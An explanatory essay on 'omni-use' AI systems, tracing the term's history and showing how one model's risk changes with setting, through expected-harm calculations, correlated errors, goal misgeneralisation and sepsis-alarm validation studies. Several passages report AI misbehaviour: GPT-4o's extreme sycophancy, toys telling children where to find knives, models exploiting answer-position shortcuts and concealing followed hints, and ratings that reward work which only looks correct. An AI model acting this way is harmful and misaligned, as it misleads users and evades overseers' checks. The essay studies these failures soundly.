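# Omni-use AI systems: how a system that is safe in one setting can become risky in another

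## What makes an AI system omni-use?

An omni-use AI system is one that people can use in a very wide range of domains with little or no modification. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the clearest example. The same model can write up the minutes of a firm's meetings, answer a shop's customers who want a refund, and draft a clinic's letters to patients about their test results. Such models also have military uses. The defence contractor Palantir has demonstrated a battlefield planning assistant built on a tuned civilian model, an example that Trusilo and Danks (2024) discuss in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*.

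When a model makes a mistake in meeting minutes, someone has to send an awkward email. The same mistake by the same model in a letter about a biopsy could do much more harm. Checking the model for office work therefore does not show that it is safe to use in a clinic.

### Basic terms

The *model* is the trained network, a very large set of numbers used to turn an input into an output. The *system* is the model together with its instructions, tools, data, interface and safeguards. A customer on a shop's website uses a system, and many systems may share one model. The *setting* is everything around a system that affects the harm it could do, including the inputs it receives, the people who use it and their purpose, the tools and permissions it has there, the stakes, and any outside safeguards, such as a doctor who reads each letter before it goes out. Tools appear in both definitions because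 what a tool can do depends on its permissions. For example, a calendar tool that can cancel a patient's appointments poses different risks from one that can only read them.

A *move* puts an unchanged model in a new setting. An *adaptation* changes the system itself to suit a new setting, for example by training it further on medical text or giving it a new objective.

Safety engineers also distinguish hazard, exposure and risk. A *hazard* is anything that could cause harm, such as a model's tendency to get dates wrong. *Exposure* is the extent to which people, or things they value, come into contact with the hazard. *Risk* combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The simplest measure of risk is expected harm, which is the number of occasions multiplied by the probability of harm on each and the size of the harm. Suppose a model gets one date in a thousand wrong. An office that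 uses it to produce a thousand sets of minutes a year, with one date in each, can expect one error, which a colleague will probably notice. A hospital that uses it to send out a hundred thousand appointment letters can expect a hundred errors, and some of those patients will miss treatment. The error rate is the same in both places, but the hospital has greater exposure and more severe harm. Expected harm is a crude measure, since a single disaster and a thousand nuisances can have the same total, but it shows how the setting affects risk.

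### Where the word comes from

The older term, *dual-use*, has never had a single meaning. In US export regulations, a dual-use item is one with both civil and military applications. An exporter looks the item up on a control list and may need a licence to ship it. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) also describes a sense from the life sciences, which goes back to the US National Research Council's Fink Report of 2004 and covers beneficial research that could also yield dangerous knowledge. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found no standard definition of a dual-use AI capability, so it relied on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025. The order applied the term to models that perform very well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons.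 In this sense, "dual-use" has much less to do with how many uses a thing has than with how bad its worst use is.

Economists study breadth through the idea of a *general-purpose technology*. The usual definition comes from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg in 1995. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) summarises it as three properties. Such a technology has general applicability, so many industries build it into what they do; technological dynamism, so it keeps improving fast; and innovational complementarities, so industries that adopt it gain reasons to innovate themselves. The electric dynamo is a standard example. Better dynamos made it worth redesigning factories, and redesigned factories increased demand for better dynamos. Innovation can also stall when producers and users each hold off because the other does.

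Vannuccini and Prytkova thought it premature to put AI in this class. Part of their case was that neural networks, with rare exceptions, could each do only the kind of task they had learned, such as recognising images or playing a game. That was a fair description in 2021, but it doesn't fit today's chatbots. Their other objection, that "AI" covers algorithms, chips, data and all the firms that supply them, and so looks more like an infrastructure than a single invention, has held up better. The economists' concept suits the study of a whole technology over decades, but someone deciding whether to allow a particular chatbot in a clinic needs a term for the individual system.

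Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, still used the phrase "dual use" when he testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 18 April 2018 (Clark, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). He said that the same technology can diagnose tumours from X-rays and train systems to surveil or target individuals, and he imagined attackers turning the cleaning robots of the near future into bomb carriers. He drew on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report OpenAI had published with others, which covers precedents from chemicals, biological engineering, cryptography and nuclear technology. Clark doubted that the traditional controls on these technologies would work for AI, because it is software that spreads widely, runs on standard hardware and has developers all over the world. He asked instead for new ethical norms among the people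 who build it.

Two months later, Clark (2018) used another word, writing in the 18 June issue of his newsletter, *Import AI #99*, that "AI is an omni-use technology". He was discussing DeepPhish, a program that learned from fraudulent web addresses that had worked in the past and generated new ones. It raised the share of fraudulent addresses that got past automated detectors from 0.69% to 20.90%. Clark was struck that the components that learn to spot fraudulent addresses can also produce them. But that is one good use and one bad use, which "dual-use" already described. He also applied the new word beyond AI, calling drones "an omni-use platform" in a later issue. He did not define the word or present it as his own. It may well be older than June 2018, and who coined it remains unclear.

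The term "omni-use" reached a wide public through Suleyman and Bhaskar's *The Coming Wave* (2023). Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft AI; Michael Bhaskar is a writer and publisher. They name four features that make AI, synthetic biology and related technologies hard to contain: asymmetric impact, very fast development, growing autonomy, and omni-use. They prefer "omni-use" to "dual-use" for technologies that serve many different purposes. In their review of the book, Mitcham and Fuchs counted the idea as part of its core analytical contribution and compared AI's effect on other technologies to that of electricity.

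Suleyman and Bhaskar describe these technologies as "inherently general and therefore omni-use", but it does not follow that each product built with them is omni-use. A product can have far fewer uses than the technology behind it, as a toaster does compared with electricity, or a bacterium engineered to make one chemical does compared with synthetic biology as a whole.

Trusilo and Danks applied the term "omni-use" to individual systems. They write that many AI systems suit "an exceedingly broad range of sectors and domains", though some may need a little tuning first. The ease of adaptation matters as much as the breadth. Any desktop computer can in principle keep a firm's books or steer a missile, but someone has to write a program for each job first. A language model will attempt a new job as soon as someone describes it. Without a limit on the work needed for each new use, the term would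 cover every computer since the 1940s and be too broad to be useful.

"General-purpose AI" is a more common term than "omni-use AI". It means AI that can competently do many different tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The EU's AI Act defines general-purpose models similarly, as joiningdots notes in *Artificial general-purpose intelligence*. The two terms overlap heavily, but "omni-use" emphasizes where people use a system more than what it can do.

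### An open list of uses

To judge whether something is dual-use, an assessor asks whether somebody could turn it to military or harmful ends. With enough expertise, the assessor can answer that question for a centrifuge. For an omni-use system, the assessor would have to ask about every use, and users keep adding new ones after the assessment is over. Trusilo and Danks make a related point when they contrast AI with lasers and combustion engines, arguing that a single application of an AI system does not reveal what it could do in others.

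Any invention can be used in ways its inventor did not foresee. Suleyman (2025), in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave*, recalls that Thomas Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts for posterity and to help the blind, and was horrified when most people wanted to play music on it. Alfred Nobel intended his explosives only for mining and railway construction. With AI, much less stands in the way of a new use. Playing music on the phonograph required a recording industry, which took years to build, whereas a chatbot user can go from asking for a recipe to asking for legal advice in one sentence, without anyone else needing to know.

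An assessor can still anticipate some uses of a system when the list of possible uses is open. Trusilo and Danks hold developers morally responsible for the reasonably foreseeable uses of their systems, including military use of civilian AI, whether or not the developer wants it. They do not accept the excuse that a developer is like a hammer manufacturer, whom nobody blames for an assault. This seems right, but the risk depends on details that are much harder to foresee than the general use. A developer can foresee that doctors will use a chatbot without knowing what patient records a particular clinic keeps or how it checks the chatbot's answers.

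*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), an article about military systems, recommends that policy debates drop "AI" as a topic and focus on specific types of system and the applications people design and use them for. This advice is good and easy to follow for a program that reads chest X-rays. A chatbot is also a specific type of system, but its developers did not design it for a short list of applications, so an assessor who follows the advice still has to choose which applications to examine.

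### A matter of degree

Counting an AI system's uses is a poor way to measure its breadth, because the count depends on how the uses are described. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform, where the use could be "social media" or "translation". If the use is described as predicting the next fragment of text, even the most versatile language model has only one. Weighting uses by the money they bring in is no better, since the same paper notes that the investment firm BlackRock's trading algorithm Aladdin would then rank as much more general than a language model.

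We can compare how widely two AI systems can be used even when we can't count all their uses. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked by searching through as many possible moves as it could. Suleyman and Bhaskar describe that method as hopeless for Go, which has far more possible continuations. Deep Blue's design was therefore unsuitable even for another board game, let alone for answering customers.

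DeepMind's AlphaFold is harder to classify because it performs one task, predicting the shape into which a protein folds, but has uses in several industries. A drug company and a maker of industrial enzymes may both want its predictions. Work on a protein's shape and function that once took weeks or months can now begin in seconds. To extend such a model to a neighbouring problem in biology, specialists would need to find suitable data and train the model again. A small amount of tuning would not enable it to draft a refund email.

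A chatbot can be tried in a new field with only a few lines of instructions, so it is far easier to extend than the other two, though it may not perform well there. Trusilo and Danks acknowledge that the effort of extending a system varies widely from one use to another. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that all AI is "crossover" technology, by which they mean civilian technology that finds uses in conflict, since an army has little use for a chess engine.

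An AI system could enter many more settings than those where AI now earns money. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) sorted AI software and robots by the work activities they help people perform, and weighted them by market value. It found that 1.6% of activities accounted for over 60% of the value, and many accounted for little or none. These figures cover narrow tools and robots as well as general-purpose models, and market value is an imperfect measure of use, since a free chatbot may add little to it even if many people rely on it. Even so, the figures suggest that many possible moves into new settings have yet to happen on any scale. The paper treats the activities with little or no AI market value as places where new generations of AI could be used, for good or for bad.

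### Breadth and danger

An AI system's breadth does not determine how dangerous it is. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the magazine Transformer, makes this case with biology as its main example. An expert who wants to develop a new biological weapon needs a model that is strong in biology, even if it cannot do unrelated tasks such as taking meeting minutes. By contrast, an early language model that writes clumsy paragraphs on any subject may offer a would-be attacker nothing they couldn't find in a public library.

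Older technologies also show that how far a technology spreads and how much damage it can do are separate questions. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) contrasts railways, which spread widely but had no destructive potential, with nuclear technology, which is enormously destructive but relatively secure under government control. It describes AI as unusual in combining wide spread with destructive potential. The claim about railways is debatable, since they moved whole armies, but the distinction still holds.

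In the terms set out earlier, breadth mainly affects exposure. It increases the number of places where a model's hazards can reach people, and it makes the serious hazards harder to find in advance. A poor model can also be hazardous. It is of little use as a weapon, but its poor quality becomes a hazard if a clinic relies on it for letters to patients.

Some hazards come from abilities that look benign. Transformer points to the extreme sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which may have played a significant part in several suicides. No attacker was involved, and a shop would want its customer service system to be agreeable.

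## How can the same system be safe in one setting and risky in another?

A model's mistake usually does harm only if nobody catches it in time. A calculation of expected harm therefore needs a term for the people and programs that check the output:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of a harmful error per use × share of errors not caught × cost of each uncaught error

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, uses almost the same breakdown. It calculates the expected loss from one use by multiplying the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure gets past the controls and does harm, and the severity of that harm. Multiplying the result by the number of uses gives the total expected loss. Nobody has yet tested whether the method as a whole improves decisions, but this calculation is ordinary probability theory.

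EU lawmakers chose a looser definition for the AI Act, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that this leaves open how to combine the two and which event the probability refers to. The choice of event can change the probability greatly. If each letter a hospital sends has a one-in-100,000 chance of containing a dangerous error, and the errors are independent, a hospital that sends 120,000 letters a year has about a 70% chance of at least one such error in that year.

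Suppose a firm uses a language model to summarise 10,000 meeting notes a month, and a hospital uses the same model to summarise 10,000 clinical letters. The letters are harder to summarise, the hospital's staff have less time to check the summaries, and a missed error does far more harm.

| | Meeting notes | Clinical letters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses per month | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Chance of a harmful error | 1% | 3% | 3 |
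| Share of errors not caught | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Cost of each uncaught error | $20 | $5,000 | 250 |
| Expected harm per month | $200 | $750,000 | 3,750 |

The hospital's expected harm is 3,750 times the firm's, even though both use the same model, because the differences between the two settings multiply (3 × 5 × 250). Most of the gap comes from the cost of each missed error, but if that cost were $20 at the hospital, as it is at the firm, the hospital's expected harm would still be 15 times as high.

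Real figures are hard to establish. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites work by Asgari and colleagues, who had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences to evaluate AI-written clinical notes. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47%, counting claims with no basis in the original data, and judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. If those rates apply to each sentence, twenty-sentence letters would contain an average of about one serious hallucination for every eight letters, which is worse than the 3% in the example. But *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 visits that used the now outdated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, which would make $5,000 per error too high. Any dollar figure for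 a missed diagnosis is also partly a moral judgement, and Srivastava declines to convert such harms into prices and add them to financial losses.

### Six differences between settings

Settings can differ in their inputs, users, purpose, tools and permissions, stakes, and outside safeguards.

An AI system is more likely to make errors on unfamiliar inputs. One cardiology clinic tried an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that the scribe turned *pantoprazole*, a drug that reduces stomach acid, into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". It also turned the heart drug *nebivolol* into a remark that the patient "reports no fun". Few office meetings would have exposed this weakness, because these drugs rarely come up in them.

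A change of users can turn a good answer into a harmful one. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, tested Kumma, a teddy bear that ran by default on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. It told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. An adult who asks where people keep knives probably wants to cook, but giving a small child the same answer is a harmful error. A small child is also less likely to recognise a bad answer, so a larger share of errors goes uncaught. OpenAI does not permit children under 13 to use its models, and it suspended the bear's maker for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). A year later the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, but an AI panda and an AI bunny still gave sexually explicit answers, as Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual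 Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports.

A harmful error is also more likely when some users try to make a system misbehave. In 2016, members of the public goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting offensive messages. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) places the case in a grey area between accident and attack, because people often provoke chatbots out of curiosity or for amusement.

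A system's purpose affects what counts as an error. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, recount how a French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres taller than advertised. Most buyers wouldn't have minded, but this one wanted to enter it in competitions with a height limit. Boine and Rolnick suggest that a hiring system may likewise need to be more accurate than an app that recognises songs.

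*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes how hospitals in Taiwan had to treat two uses of the same language model differently. When the model organised patients' vital signs for nurses' notes, it sometimes added an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers instructed it to add no new values and required nurses to confirm every note, but they still judged the remaining risk unacceptable, so they now display the original readings instead. The model seemed more reliable when it only had to pick out and summarise findings from written reports.

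New tools and permissions can increase both the share of errors that go uncaught and the harm each one does. If a shop's chatbot can only explain the refund policy, an employee can correct a wrong answer before the shop pays a refund. If the chatbot can issue refunds itself, the same misunderstanding costs the shop money immediately. Srivastava uses a hypothetical refund system like this to show that an evaluator who checks only whether the system completes its tasks can miss a serious weakness in its controls. One good control is a check on the shop's server that rejects any refund above a fixed limit, whatever the model writes. This caps the loss from each wrong refund, though the model may make as many errors as before.

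The same kind of error can do more harm in one setting than in another. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study of doctors' feedback on AI summaries of patient records, one summary described a narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the narrowing was "moderate". That error could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment, whereas a similar error in a summary of restaurant reviews might lead someone to a disappointing meal.

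Safeguards outside the system determine how many of its errors go uncorrected. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

Reviewers do much worse when they trust the AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to read, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment was artificial, so the numbers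 may differ in a real clinic. But a hospital can't assume that a doctor who signs every letter will catch most errors.

### What the average leaves out

Expected harm is an average, and the harm in any particular month may be very different. The hospital in the invented example can expect 300 harmful errors a month before anyone checks the letters. If the errors are independent of each other, the number will nearly always be between 250 and 350. But all 10,000 letters go through the same model, so one fault can affect them all. Suppose the model makes no errors in 97% of months and, after a faulty update, gets every letter wrong in the other 3%. The average is still 300, but the hospital occasionally has to deal with 10,000 errors in one month. Other hospitals that use the same model may be affected in the same month, which would make it hard for them to take each other's patients.

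Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much copies of a model err together. They had ten copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on the answers to factual questions. The correlation between the errors of any two copies was about 0.70, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. For *N* forecasters with correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

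*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

With ten copies, this comes to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4. The copies tended to be right or wrong together, and using forty barely helped. The questions concerned common misconceptions, which may have inflated the correlation, and larger models may behave differently. Still, asking the same model ten times is a poor substitute for asking ten people.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such excess agreement can virtually disappear with a different baseline.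 This is a fair objection to the 33% figure, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But if a hospital uses one model to check another, a mistake they share gets through whatever its cause.

Shared errors therefore also affect the third term of the formula, the share of errors not caught. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an article on software security, cites a study in which Nogueira and colleagues tested programs written by twelve models. The programs failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their faults were independent, and a majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as expected. A checker that catches 90% of human errors may catch a far smaller share of the errors made by a model like itself, so an evaluator should measure its catch rate on the kinds of errors it will face in use.

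Correlation can also concentrate harm on the same people. If one bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, they can normally try another. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that this protects the applicant much less if the banks' errors are correlated. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuited to the job, so errors don't account for the whole gap.

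Deliberate misuse fits the formula badly because it has no fixed rate. Qi and colleagues observe that even if people trigger a flaw by accident only once in a million uses, an attacker may be able to exploit it every time. At 10,000 letters a month, the accident would happen about once in eight years, but an attacker who finds the flaw could cause the same failure several times in one morning. No one could predict this from the record of past accidents. Qi and colleagues therefore favour planning for the worst case where there are attackers. Srivastava's expected-loss calculation excludes misuse, as well as harm from a system that works as its designers intended.

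Rare catastrophes cause a different problem, since the formula can include them correctly and still give a misleading result. Consider two more invented uses:

- A shop's model writes 10,000 replies to customers a month, and one in a hundred contains an uncaught error that costs $100. Expected harm is $10,000 a month.
- A chemical plant's model makes 10,000 adjustments to equipment a month, and one in ten million causes an accident that costs $10 million. Expected harm is again $10,000 a month.

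If the errors are independent, the shop will lose between $7,000 and $13,000 in almost every month. The most it could lose in a month is $1 million, if every reply were wrong. The plant will lose nothing in 999 months out of 1,000, but a single error there would cost $10 million. A year-long trial at the plant would have about a 99% chance of passing without an accident, so the plant's system would probably look safer than the shop's.

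One remedy is to list what could go wrong instead of calculating a single total. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the approach of Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 defined risk by a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The plant's accident would stand out on such a list even though it adds nothing unusual to the average. Good estimates of likelihood are harder to get. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for the most advanced AI as still nascent compared with other safety-critical fields.

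### Moves that lower risk

Moving a system to a new setting can also reduce risk. In the simplest case, the reverse of the invented example, a model goes from summarising clinical letters to summarising meetings. Moving a model into a clinic can lower risk too, if it checks people's work instead of replacing it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) examines such a use of GPT-4o, the same model that ran the teddy bear, at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Penda Health, which owns the clinics, gave the model instructions based on local guidelines but did not train it further. The model ran in the background while clinicians filled in a patient's record. A green light meant no concerns, a yellow one offered optional advice, and a red one required the clinician to read a warning before going on. The clinician still made every decision. The designers had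 to set the thresholds carefully, because clinicians who see too many warnings start to ignore them.

The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patient safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

The formula alone misses this benefit because it counts only the harm from the model's errors. GPT-4o surely gave some bad advice in Nairobi, but it also caught mistakes that would otherwise have reached patients. Srivastava therefore measures a system's impact against a stated baseline of what would have happened without it. A clinic whose doctors already made very few mistakes would gain less from the same tool, and might do worse if the doctors came to trust it too much.

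The benefit to patients in Nairobi is less certain than the fall in errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference was not statistically significant. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

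## Do systems keep working when the conditions around them change?

An AI system can fail in new conditions even if nobody has modified or misused it. Developers train and test a system on a sample of inputs, and its accuracy score measures how well it did on that sample. A *distribution shift* is a difference between those inputs and the ones the system receives later. It can happen when a system is used in a new place, such as a hospital that installs a program trained on data from other hospitals. It can also happen over time, as when a hospital that has used the same program for years starts seeing many patients with a new disease.

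Sometimes the system loses skill. The AI scribe that garbled drug names had probably encountered few of them before. At other times the system keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal, because two goals called for the same behaviour in training and for different behaviour only later. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, which they call *goal misgeneralisation*. They think it may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, since a system that is good at pursuing the wrong goal can do harm that a less skilled one could not. That is plausible for a capable system that acts on its own, but in a hospital alarm, a loss of skill alone can be deadly.

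### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to play by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a reward. It got 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A computer generated the levels, so memorising a few of them would not help. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

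The network learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the network still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn.

Talk of a network's "goal" can sound like mind-reading, so the researchers defined it by behaviour. They take a record τ of what the system saw and did, and compare two probabilities. One, *p*_agt(τ), is the probability of that record if the system were pursuing some reward, averaged over the rewards it might be pursuing. The other, *p*_dev(τ), is the probability of the same record if the system were a mechanism with no goal at all. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the system earns little of the intended reward in the new conditions and,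 on average,

*p*_agt(τ) > *p*_dev(τ)

The system does badly at its task but looks as if it is doing something else on purpose. The researchers calculated both probabilities in a small grid world, where this is feasible. For CoinRun, they argued more informally and ran further tests to rule out the possibility that the network was heading for the wall.

In another experiment, they trained a network to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. It is unclear whether this was a mistake. If the developers wanted lines, it was a failure, but nothing in training had settled whether the colour or the shape mattered.

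The two goals don't have to match perfectly in training, either. In a third game, the network earned a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the network routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though it had no use for the extra keys.

More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. The maze required more variation. The network kept using one corner as a guide until Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in quite a large region around it.

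But a developer has to know what to vary. The CoinRun levels differed in layout and difficulty, but the coin was always by the right-hand wall. The breadth of a chatbot's training data is therefore limited reassurance, because data covering thousands of subjects may still contain a coincidence that nobody has noticed.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) presents a training method meant to find such cases automatically. Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mix of situations, so a rare situation has little effect. This method instead minimises the worst *regret*, the gap between the system's score and the best score possible in that situation. A network that runs past a coin in an unusual place has a large regret there, however rare such levels are. The early results are promising, but current versions of the method do not prevent the failure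 in every case, and it can only choose among situations that the training environment can produce.

### The same failure in language models

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes an example closer to chatbots than a game-playing network is. Researchers trained language models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Although every label was correct, the models learned to favour that position, including on data they had not been trained on.

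Training may not be necessary. The same paper describes a 2023 experiment that only rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the answer was always A. Accuracy fell by up to 36%, and the models gave reasons for choosing A without mentioning the pattern. Someone who reads only a model's final answer can easily miss this kind of influence. In a 2026 study by Young, also cited there, models received misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where they followed a hint, they acknowledged it in their reasoning but not in their answer.

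These experiments establish that language models can pick up a shortcut that coincides with the right answer. They give little evidence of how often this happens by accident, since no developer would put every correct answer in the same place. A more realistic worry is one raised in a review, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), which argues that training on ratings from people or programs may reward work that looks correct instead of work that is correct. Work that looks correct usually is correct when the grader can check it, but it may not be when a user asks for something too long or too technical to check. This is an argument, not an experimental finding, but the mechanism is the same as with the coin. The review adds that one remedy, grading each step of a model's reasoning, has mostly been tried on mathematics, where steps are easy to check. Success there does not establish that the method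 would detect a model pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection, damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, offers hospitals a program that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version, released in 2018.

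Epic reported an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83 for the sepsis prediction program. This is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect program would get 1.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the program on records of 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital system between December 2018 and October 2019, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve was only 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the program flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The program identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics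 from their doctors.

Epic's program seems to have done worse at Michigan because the researchers there measured sepsis differently, not because the program had moved to a new hospital. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician stepped in. The program could therefore score well by recognising patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, only based on a different definition. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

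So much of the drop from about 0.8 to 0.63 may come from a difference in how performance was measured. The program might have done just as badly at the hospitals where Epic developed it if it had been measured Michigan's way. The case resembles the coin example because a doctor's suspicion and the disease usually appear together in hospital records, but an alarm is useful only when the disease comes before the suspicion.

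A later study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence about moving a system between settings, because it applied one definition of sepsis everywhere. It followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems that had switched to the second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, while the first kept running silently in the background. To make the comparison fair, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the program caught 60% of sepsis cases.

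| | First version, Michigan, 2021 study | First version, four health systems, 2026 study | Second version, same four, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60% (fixed) | 60% (fixed) |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The first version's results ranged from poor to good across hospitals, though the program and the definition were the same. The second version did better at every site, and about as well as Epic's own tests had suggested. But every site had first tuned it on its own past patients, so it was adapted to each hospital rather than simply moved there. Wong and colleagues could not tell how it would have done without the tuning.

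Large differences between sites remained even then. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer cases, perhaps far fewer. The program was weaker at large specialist hospitals, whose patients have more complicated conditions and more often develop sepsis after admission. It also cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases had already begun by then, and the researchers left those cases out of the accuracy figures.

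A good area under the curve can also hide how much work an alarm creates for staff, who would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an area under the curve of 0.86 for the second version when it counted each patient once, and 0.62 when it counted every prediction. These studies also don't show whether the second version saves lives. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

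Another sepsis program has worked better outside the hospital that built it. Duke University's hospital developed Sepsis Watch for its own emergency department. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it at Summa Health, a community health system, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. The test covered 205,005 encounters in four emergency departments, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, calls the performance strong but says such results are uncommon. It may have helped that the program went from one emergency department to others. The Epic results suggest that sepsis is easier to predict in emergency departments than on the wards.

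### General-purpose models in new clinics

Epic's program and Sepsis Watch each do one job, and their developers know which patients' data the programs were trained on. Epic used about 405,000 encounters for its first version. A hospital can compare those patients with its own before it buys the program. A language model trained on a large part of the internet has no comparable group, so it is much harder to tell in advance which patients, languages or drug names will differ from its training data.

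The Nairobi study is encouraging because GPT-4o helped clinicians there even though it was not built for Kenyan primary care. But the system had been lightly adapted with local instructions, and the study did not compare the model's accuracy in Nairobi with its accuracy elsewhere. The model could have been much less accurate in Nairobi than in other settings and still have been useful.

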